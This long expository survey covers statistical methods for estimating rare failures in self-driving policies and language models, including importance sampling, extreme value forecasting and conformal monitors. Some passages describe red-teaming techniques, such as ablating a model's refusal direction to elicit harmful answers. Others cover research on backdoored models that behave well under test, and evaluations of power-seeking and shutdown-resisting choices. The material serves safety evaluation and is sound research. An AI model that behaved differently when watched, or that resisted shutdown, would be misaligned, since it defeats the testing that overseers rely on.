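Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Relative to p², it equals

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's trips that end in a crash, and χ² is the chi-square divergence between the mix of crashes in the tested distribution and the mix in the proposal. Making crashes more common reduces (1 − r)/r, but χ² is zero only if the different kinds of crash keep their original proportions. A perfect proposal would produce only crashes, in those proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But the service would already have to know p to build this proposal.

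### A proposal that misses one kind of crash

Suppose the policy crashes on only two kinds of trip. In 0.6 trips per million, a cyclist rides out from behind a van, and in 0.4 per million, a lorry sheds its load. The table compares four ways of sampling trips.

| Proposal | Cyclist trips | Lorry trips | Runs for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested distribution itself | 0.6 per million | 0.4 per million | 100 million |
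| Both kinds, in the right proportions | 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 100 |
| Both kinds, with too few lorries | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | 150 |
| Half cyclist trips, half ordinary sampling | 50 per cent | 0.2 per million | 80 million |

The two proposals that include plenty of both crashes remove the need for nearly all the runs, even when the proportions are somewhat wrong. Engineers might build the last proposal if they knew about the cyclists but not the lorries. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 end in a cyclist crash, and the estimate is 0.60 crashes per million with an apparent standard error of 0.006, or 1 per cent. The chance that the runs include a lorry is only 0.2 per cent, so almost every test campaign using this proposal gives a crash rate 40 per cent too low.

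This failure is called under-coverage. The estimator is still right on average, because one campaign in 500 includes a lorry crash. That crash has a weight of 2, which raises the campaign's estimate to about 200 crashes per million. If lorries shed their loads ten times as often, the true rate would be 4.6 per million, but 98 per cent of campaigns would still give an estimate of 0.6.

The 10,000 runs prove much less than the small standard error suggests. About 5,000 of them came from the tested distribution, and none of those contained a lorry crash. By the rule of three, crashes of kinds the engineers did not stage could therefore occur on up to 600 trips per million.

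Importance sampling can support a certificate if the service knows an upper limit on the weights. If the proposal makes every crash scenario at least 1,000 times as common, p is at most a thousandth of the crash probability under the proposal, and 3,000 runs without a crash certify that p is at most one in a million. But because probabilities add up to 1, a proposal can make scenarios 1,000 times as common only if they together make up at most 0.1 per cent of tested trips. The service would have to know that the policy never crashes on the other 99.9 per cent.

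### Simulated traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. They trained models of the five surrounding drivers on recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to find a proposal. This method simulates a batch of trips, selects the most dangerous 1 per cent or so, shifts the proposal towards them and repeats. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. The rarest of these events had a probability of about one in 100,000.

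The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For a policy that did not use cameras, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 20 events per million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for plain simulation. But learning that proposal took another 500,000 runs. Plain simulation with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5, so for this policy alone the method lost accuracy. It did better for the camera-based policy, where learning took only 20,000 runs. The proposal's starting positions and speeds also had half the variance of ordinary traffic, so it may have sampled some situations too rarely.

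Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger reductions in testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The surrounding cars in their tests learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Training deletes the uneventful moments and joins the critical ones together, applying Liu and Feng's argument that ordinary moments contribute mostly noise. They tested a real automated car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and estimated that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

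One likely reason for the difference is that a trip's weight is the product of the ratios for every random choice the proposal alters. If the proposal changed the probabilities of 9,000 choices by 0.1 per cent each, all in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of about 8,000. Altering only a few critical choices avoids this.

Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to disturb the traffic until the car fails, rewarding failures and penalizing improbable disturbances. The failure it finds helps engineers decide what to fix, but doesn't give them the car's total failure probability. If the most likely crash scenario has a probability of one in a billion per trip, and 5,000 other crash scenarios are each half as likely, the car crashes on about 2.5 trips per million, or about 2,500 times as often as the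 most likely scenario occurs.

### What Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation certifies

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method meant to prevent under-coverage. It begins with a theorem about how badly under-coverage can mislead. For example, suppose X is a standard normal variable and a crash occurs if X is above 5 or below −4.5. A proposal centred on 5 correctly estimates the upper tail at 0.29 per million. The lower tail has a probability of 3.4 per million, but the proposal would reach it about once in 10²¹ runs. The estimated crash probability is therefore 13 times too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error.

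The remedy is to centre part of the proposal on each dominating point, which is roughly the most likely failure in its own region. If the proposal covers them all, the estimator can qualify for what Arief and colleagues call an efficiency certificate. This guarantees that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only as a power of ln(1/p), whereas for plain simulation it grows as 1/p. The certificate applies to the estimator's efficiency and places no limit on how often the car crashes.

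Nobody knows all the dominating points of a learned policy, so the method estimates an upper bound on p instead. It assumes that danger is monotone, meaning any scenario more extreme in every respect than a crash is also a crash. Each safe simulation then proves that all scenarios milder in every respect are safe. The method treats all other scenarios as possible crashes and uses a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that encloses them all. It then finds the dominating points of the enclosed region and estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. Because the region contains every crash, its probability can't be lower than p. At the chosen confidence level, the estimate is therefore at most a small percentage below p, but it may be far above.

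In a two-dimensional test, a simple cross-entropy proposal found only one of the two dominating points. It underestimated the probability by about 50 per cent, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. The new method's bounds always contained the true value. A second test simulated a car following a human driver who changed acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. To check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, the method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

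A longer version of the paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), extends the theory from normal distributions to most others with thin tails. The monotone assumption is harder to relax, and the method has no guarantee without it. The assumption is plausible for a car that brakes in front of another, though Arief and colleagues describe even that task as only close to monotone. It fails for many ordinary hazards. For example, a cyclist who swerves slightly may hit the taxi, while one who swerves further passes behind it.

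### Rare outputs of language models

Language models suit importance sampling in one respect, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can compute the exact probability of any text it might write. Testers can therefore calculate the importance weights without a model of other road users. For a fixed request, the randomness comes from the model's choice of words, and testers can estimate how often it would give a harmful answer.

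In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that a single answer to each request reveals little. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it sampled its words at random and made 10,000 attempts at each.

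Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the same model. They record the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusal. Partly removing this direction makes the model more likely to comply. To keep the importance weights stable, they can mix the unsafe model's word probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few words. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests.

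The estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are hard to check because the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, and finding no harmful answers in that many samples is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. One published estimate, for the model Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹². It could be correct, but a proposal that missed the way the model usually reaches a harmful answer could also produce such a low number. The method also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

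Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events and could check their estimates. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. A score rewards the copy for getting closer to the event, even before any example has appeared, and a penalty limits how far the copy's word probabilities differ from the original's. The method increases the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. The main events were simple, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in the text. At each step the original model gives the exact probability that the word comes next, and adding up these probabilities over ordinary samples gives an accurate reference value even if the word never appears.

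The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), with texts of up to 50 tokens (short pieces of words). The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95 per cent of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computation, including training.

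| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples with the new method | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word in 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 per million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 per million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in any order, in 10 tokens | 6.6 per thousand | 455 | 256 | none (about 146 times dearer) |

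The savings are very large for single rare words and much smaller for combinations, which can occur in more ways. A failure such as an agent deleting important data would be closer to a combination. For comparison, the sampling method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* found no events rarer than about one in 100,000 with a slightly larger computing budget.

Yang and colleagues measure error as the number of powers of ten between an estimate and the true value, and report the 95th percentile across repeats. With 128 samples per estimate, this was 1.17 for GPT-2's rarest events, so 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. They avoid the usual measure, mean squared relative error, because it can favour under-coverage. It gives an estimate of zero an error of 1, but an estimate ten times too high an error of 81. In one case, the event with the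 worst estimates, mostly far too low, showed the greatest improvement by that measure.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding which risks to investigate. But to conclude that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need an estimate below one in ten million, and would have to trust that the error was no larger than in the tests. Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights cannot certify that the samples covered every route to failure. For instance, a score based on delete commands could miss an agent that destroyed files by overwriting them.

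### Estimating the risk from a network's internals

All the methods so far need examples of the failure, or at least a search that can find them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's structure instead. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and calculating it requires no catastrophic input. But if they are always active together, the probability is one in 100.

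The organisation's main concern is a model that behaves well whenever its input shows signs of being a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never find an input that triggers the change, but analysing the network's internals might reveal the part that detects the date.

One version of the proposal approximates the network's activity by a normal distribution and calculates how each layer changes its mean and covariance. The Alignment Research Center calls such layer-by-layer methods fundamentally flawed because they discard information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next recomputes it and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent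 coin flips estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement. Accurate estimates are also computationally infeasible for arbitrary networks, so the organisation aims only for estimates good enough to detect deliberate misbehaviour.

In early experiments, methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity did not beat importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, then ran a fuller comparison on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

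Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real failure. Without an adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros. It splits each recorded pattern of activity into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so n recordings give n² artificial ones. The method treats the parts as independent, and its errors on rare events were mainly overestimates.

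Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If an activity pattern has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of six successive levels, given that it reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million. The program keeps the patterns that reach a level, copies them, varies the copies at random and repeats the process for the next level. Under an error measure that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the other. When the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety assessor would usually prefer an overestimate, but neither method proves an upper bound. Splitting also draws its patterns from a fitted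 distribution, so its accuracy depends on the fit.

These results make estimating from a model's internals a reasonable research direction, but so far the evidence comes from tiny models and single tokens. A network that recognises the year 2032 would be a much harder test.

### Errors in the distribution itself

An importance-sampling estimate gives the failure rate under the distribution Q that appears in the weights. If the service's simulator makes lorries shed their loads on 0.04 trips per million instead of 0.4, a perfect estimator will give a crash rate of 0.64 per million instead of 1.0, and more runs will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probabilities are meaningful only if developers can estimate the distribution of real traffic. An inaccurate traffic model can still help engineers find dangerous scenarios, so a simulator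 may be useful for improving a policy before it is accurate enough to certify one.

For language models, the distribution of users' requests is the uncertain part. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent. If one user in 100,000 chose that wording, it would add 1.9 harmful answers per million requests, about twice the rate for the original wording.

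## Can near-failures predict failures that have not yet been seen?

Importance sampling needs a way to make failures happen. Many tests contain no failures but plenty of close calls, such as a taxi that stops just short of a cyclist. If the service scores each trip by how close it came to a crash, it can measure how quickly scores become rarer as they get worse, then extrapolate to the score at which a crash occurs. This method uses extreme value theory, which Fisher and Tippett pioneered in 1928 and which is now widely used in meteorology, hydrology and finance, according to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018).

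### Maxima, exceedances and the shape of a tail

A common score in driving is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Negating the lowest value on each trip gives a score that is higher for more dangerous trips and zero for a crash.

One way to study the extremes is to divide the data into blocks, such as days, and keep the highest score in each. As the blocks get longer, the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, may settle down to a limit. If it does, the limit must have the form

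G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, whose tail falls slowly, like a power law. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially. A negative ξ gives the Weibull family, which has a maximum score.

Block maxima discard every other high score in the block. The alternative is to keep all scores above a high threshold u. Under the same condition, the probability that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

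(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with the same ξ but a different σ. This is the generalised Pareto distribution.

These results hold only in the limit, so they don't guarantee that a particular threshold is high enough. The service must also assume that the fitted curve keeps its shape from the threshold to a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes this as an implicit assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate. Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility result shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

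Suppose 100 of the service's 100,000 test trips have a time to collision below one second, and the fitted σ is 0.15 seconds. The forecast crash rate depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Forecast crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 |

With 100 close calls, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish the last three rows. At ξ = −0.2, the curve ends at a time to collision of 0.25 seconds, so a crash has zero probability under that curve.

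### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply extreme value theory to language models. Each answer is either harmful or not, but the probability that a query produces a harmful answer is continuous. They call this the query's elicitation probability, p. A query with p = 0.0001 will probably get a safe answer in a test, yet it is closer to failure than one with p = 0.000001.

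They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ. This is how a Gumbel tail behaves. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to find the score that one query in n would exceed, which is their forecast for the riskiest of n deployed queries.

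For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.000001 and the top query in 1,000 has 0.0001. The values of −log p (natural log) are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.5. Two more tenfold increases give 6.1 and then 4.1, so the top query in 100,000 has a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

Halving the second probability would lower this forecast to 0.6 per cent, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9 per cent. The choice of scale matters even more, because a straight line in log p through the same two points would reach 100 per cent at one query in 100,000.

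The 1.7 per cent applies to a single query. If the line holds indefinitely, the average over all queries is about 1.3 harmful answers per million. More than 90 per cent of that average comes from the riskiest one in 1,000 queries, so an evaluation set of 1,000 would contain almost no direct evidence about them.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. For four Claude models, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling answers. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

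A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Each question offered a choice between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in powers of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
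| Share of queries likely to elicit a key harmful word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployment, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

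The forecasts are probably most useful for comparing options. Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The choice was correct 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more common winner. It was correct 79 per cent of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

In realistic use, a harmful answer can take many forms, so its probability p is hard to measure. Angell and colleagues estimate p by importance sampling, and report that extreme value forecasts based on these estimates can accurately predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

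### When the line is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among another 2,050 prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

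They trace the error to several sources. Random variation in the highest evaluation scores usually pushes the forecast up, because the standard method treats the top score as less extreme than it is on average. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way, making it too low if the tail is heavier than exponential. The forecast is also too low if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input missing from the evaluation set.

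The most serious problem is a kind of input missing from the evaluation set, because the available scores may not reflect it at all. In the worked example, suppose one query in 20,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 95 per cent chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the forecast would still give the riskiest of 100,000 queries a 1.7 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, even though about five of those queries would produce one every time.

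Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. The adjustments may lower a risk score but not raise it. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

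Making failures predictable is a sensible goal for training. The method can succeed even when the small evaluation set lacks the rare input, but the large training set has to contain it. If the training set omits a phrase, the deployed model could have rare failures that are still unpredictable.

### From near misses to crashes

Traffic engineers have used near-misses in a similar way for two decades. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko related right-angle crashes at urban junctions to the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that near-miss counts alone don't give the probability of a crash. Engineers therefore fit the tail of a probability distribution to the near-misses and extrapolate it to the point of collision.

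Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such forecasts with police records. They simulated human traffic at five junctions in Leeds for five separate hours each, using a driver model trained on recorded traffic. They then fitted tails to the times to collision, either separately for each hour or to all five hours together. These are the results for four of the junctions, in crashes per year:

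| Junction | Recorded, with 95 per cent interval | Forecast from separate fits | Forecast from combined fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Forecasts from the separate fits agreed with the crash records, within the intervals, at all five junctions, and forecasts from the combined fits did so at three. This is encouraging, but the intervals are so wide that the test is easy to pass. At junction b, two ways of analysing the same simulated traffic gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 180. At junction c, the combined fit had ξ = −0.33, so its tail stopped short of a collision and it forecast zero crashes, although the police had recorded two in three years.

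The conversion to annual crashes also has problems. Liu and colleagues matched the simulated traffic to the weekday morning peak, then scaled the result to every hour of the year, including nights. Their formula appears to omit the number of near-misses per hour. If ten per hour exceeded the threshold, the forecast for junction d would rise from 4.25 crashes a year to 42.5. The agreement with police records may therefore be partly luck.

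Counting the simulated crashes directly worked much worse. It gave no crashes at some junctions and 47,304 a year at junction d. The driver model had learned from many near-misses but few or no crashes, so its near-misses were more realistic than its crashes.

In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) fitted block maxima from 28 sites on one road in Miami. For near-misses between vehicles at junctions, their simpler model estimated the tail's shape parameter, ξ, at −0.31. A version that let some effects vary between sites estimated it at −0.68, so the estimated shape depended on modelling choices. They ask readers to treat the results as a measure of relative risk, not as predictions of observed crashes. The recordings deliberately include an unusually large share of complicated interactions, so they don't represent ordinary traffic.

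The choice of near-miss measure is another source of error. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that estimated collision probabilities depend heavily on the measure. Time to collision reaches zero in both a gentle bump and a fatal crash, so the taxi service would need a second measure, such as impact speed, to forecast serious crashes. A measure based on other vehicles would also fail to detect a taxi driving into a construction trench.

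### The shifted power law

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, look for the tail in individual movements instead of near-misses. A neural network predicts a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for its own error. Let s be the size of the actual error in these standard deviations, and let δ be the probability of a larger one. Chen and colleagues propose that

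s = a(δ^k − 1), with a > 0 and k < 0.

Solving for the probability gives δ = (1 + s/a)^(1/k). This is the generalised Pareto formula with ξ = −k and σ = −ak, so the law has a heavy tail. The formula is applied from zero upwards instead of only above a high threshold, which is a stronger assumption because one curve must fit both ordinary and extreme behaviour.

The data came from human drivers in Germany, the United States and China, and from automated vehicles in the United States and Europe, including cars with adaptive cruise control. The curve explained about 97 per cent of the variation on average, and 74 per cent in the worst case. Chen and colleagues also compared the observed share of errors beyond five standard deviations with the predicted share. The ratio of observed to predicted averaged 0.88 for the power law and about 71,000 for a standard normal distribution.

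The second ratio is less impressive than it looks. A standard normal variable falls more than five standard deviations from its mean about six times in ten million, so the ratio implies that about 4 per cent of the observed errors were that large. In one dataset it was 30 per cent. Errors this common do not test rare behaviour, and they suggest that the network's standard deviations were much too small. A normal distribution with a fitted spread would have been a fairer comparison. The fits also appear to use the same data to fit and judge the curve. A test of extrapolation would fit the curve to moderate errors and predict held-out extreme ones.

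Crash rates in simulation provide a more independent check. When vehicles drew their random accelerations from the power law, simulated human drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. Simulated automated vehicles had 1.3, compared with a real range of 0.6 to 1.0. Simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles when the accelerations came from the normal distribution. The power law clearly did better, but the reported test statistic implies that human drivers had only about four crashes in the power-law simulation, which would be compatible with any rate from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles.

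A power law also has no upper limit, whereas tyre grip limits how hard a real car can brake. The curve must therefore stop matching real braking at some point, and the data used to fit it may not show where.

### Forecasts, certificates and early warnings

A statistician can put a confidence interval around any of these forecasts, but the interval assumes that the fitted curve still holds at the failure. A certificate would need a proof or separate evidence that it does. The curve may not hold for a learned driver, because its near-misses and crashes can have different causes. When the taxi detects a hazard, it may brake late and produce a near-miss, and the service can fit a tail to many such events. But the taxi doesn't brake at all for a hazard it fails to detect. If undetected hazards cause one crash per million trips, they could account for nearly all the crashes and still be absent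 from the near-miss data.

The forecast can also fail if the distribution of inputs changes. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. In driving, a new city or software version could change both how often near-misses occur and what share of them become crashes.

Validation can expose some of these problems early. The service could fit its curve to the first 100,000 trips and forecast the closest calls in the next 100,000. With ξ = 0 in the example above, it should expect 0.7 trips with a time to collision below 0.25 seconds. If the curve were right, the chance of five such trips would be about 1 in 1,500, so observing five would be strong evidence of a heavier tail, possibly before anyone was hurt. The service could also repeat the fit with other thresholds and near-miss measures.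 If the forecasts differed by a factor of 100, the data would not be enough to settle the question.

Counting minor crashes would test whether the near-miss measure is related to real collisions. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, the service would have about five crashes in a million trips. If its curve had forecast 0.5 crashes and that forecast were correct, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 6,000, so five crashes would be strong evidence against the forecast. A count that matched the forecast would be weaker evidence in its favor, at least for serious crashes.

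These checks can't test a forecast beyond the range of the validation data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, to sets small enough to evaluate directly. To be reasonably sure of seeing a failure mechanism that occurs once in a million trips, the taxi service would still need the 3.0 million trips required by the zero-failure test. A forecast that proves wrong after 100,000 trips can therefore be a reason to delay a launch, but passing that check doesn't remove the need for the remaining 2.9 million trips.

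## Can a monitor during operation supply the missing guarantee?

The taxi service could watch for danger during each trip instead of forecasting how often its policy will crash. A monitor is a separate program that scores how risky the situation looks, perhaps ten times a second. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor hands control to a fallback, such as a remote operator or an emergency stop. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold that gives the monitor a guarantee. It needs no model of traffic and works with any score, although a poor score will cause many false alarms.

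### Setting the threshold

Suppose the service has recordings of N trips that ended in a serious crash, probably from a simulator. For each trip, it finds the highest score the monitor gave while there was still time to avoid the crash. It then chooses a tolerated miss rate α and sets the threshold at the kth lowest of these scores, where k is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 999 crash trips and α at 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth lowest score.

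The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new crash trips would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The next crash trip is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the crash only if the trip lands in one of the lowest k places, so

Pr(no warning before a crash) ≤ k/(N + 1) ≤ α.

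Conformal risk control extends this from misses to any loss between 0 and some maximum B. The service picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the N calibration trips + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

The added B is the largest possible loss on the next trip. The expected loss on that trip is then at most α, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Earlier braking could violate this condition if the car behind runs into the taxi. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise or fall as the setting becomes more cautious. Its bound has an extra term for how much the chosen setting depends on any single calibration case.

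### The same million trips

With 99 crash trips and α at 1 per cent, the threshold is the lowest score. With 98, k is zero and the monitor has to stop every trip. In general, the lowest miss rate a monitor can guarantee from N unsafe runs is 1/(N + 1), a limit given in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). That paper's experiments used 25 unsafe quadcopter flights, so the lowest rate its method could guarantee was 3.8 per cent. For a rival method that had to reserve 10 flights for calibration, it was 9.1 per cent. The method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) likewise needs about 1/α examples, and its driver-warning and robot-grasping monitors stayed within the guaranteed miss rate with few false alarms.

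Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration trips that ended in a crash. With fewer, the only threshold valid for every distribution of scores is one that always stops the taxi.

The service doesn't need such a low miss rate, because the monitor only has to catch the crashes that the policy would otherwise have. The brisk policy from the first section has 100 serious crashes per million trips. If the fallback always worked, a miss rate of 1 per cent would bring this down to the target, and 99 recorded crashes would be enough, but the policy would need about 990,000 trips to produce them. A policy with 1,000 crashes per million trips would produce crashes ten times as fast, but it would need a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. That would require 999 recorded crashes, which would again take about a million trips.

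This is still fewer than the 3.0 million trips of the zero-failure test, but only because the conformal guarantee is weaker, as it averages over possible calibration samples as well as future trips. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the formula for how the true rate varies between calibration samples. With 99 crashes, there is a 37 per cent chance that the threshold misses more than 1 per cent of future crashes. A fleet would use that one threshold for millions of trips, so an unlucky calibration sample would affect all of them. To be 95 per cent confident that the threshold misses no more than 1 per cent of future crashes, the service needs 299 crashes, which take about 3.0 million trips to collect.

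A simulator could produce 299 crashes in far fewer runs. The guarantee would then depend on real crashes resembling the simulated ones and occurring in the same proportions.

The guarantee also limits the average miss rate across all crashes, not the rate for each kind. If 99 crashes in 100 involve cyclists and one involves a lorry, the monitor can miss every lorry crash and still meet the 1 per cent limit. Guaranteeing the same limit separately for ten kinds of crash would require at least 99 recordings of each.

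Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many labelled examples are needed to give each group a separate guarantee when a system acts only if it is confident enough. They use exact binomial bounds and allow a 5 per cent chance that any certificate is wrong. Suppose 95 per cent of a system's actions are correct and the developer wants to certify that at least 90 per cent are. For a single group, the developer needs 179 labelled examples to have an 80 per cent chance of obtaining the certificate. With fifty groups, each needs 450. If only 91 per cent of the actions are correct, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, so a narrow margin above the certified level increases the number of examples needed much more than a large number of groups does.

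### False alarms and missed failures

Recordings of failures are scarce and often dangerous to make, so many robot monitors use only successful runs. The service could do the same by recording the highest score from each of N safe trips and setting the threshold near the top of those scores. If the trips are exchangeable, this limits the probability of an alarm on the next safe trip. It doesn't limit missed crashes, because even a monitor that never gives an alarm, and so misses every crash, has a false-alarm rate of zero.

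Using the highest score from each complete trip solves one problem, the accumulation of false alarms over repeated checks. A fifteen-minute trip contains 9,000 checks, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per check could produce an alarm on nearly every trip. Clarke and Stellato describe the same problem in a program that repeatedly checks whether to stop, and avoid it by calibrating one threshold on whole runs.

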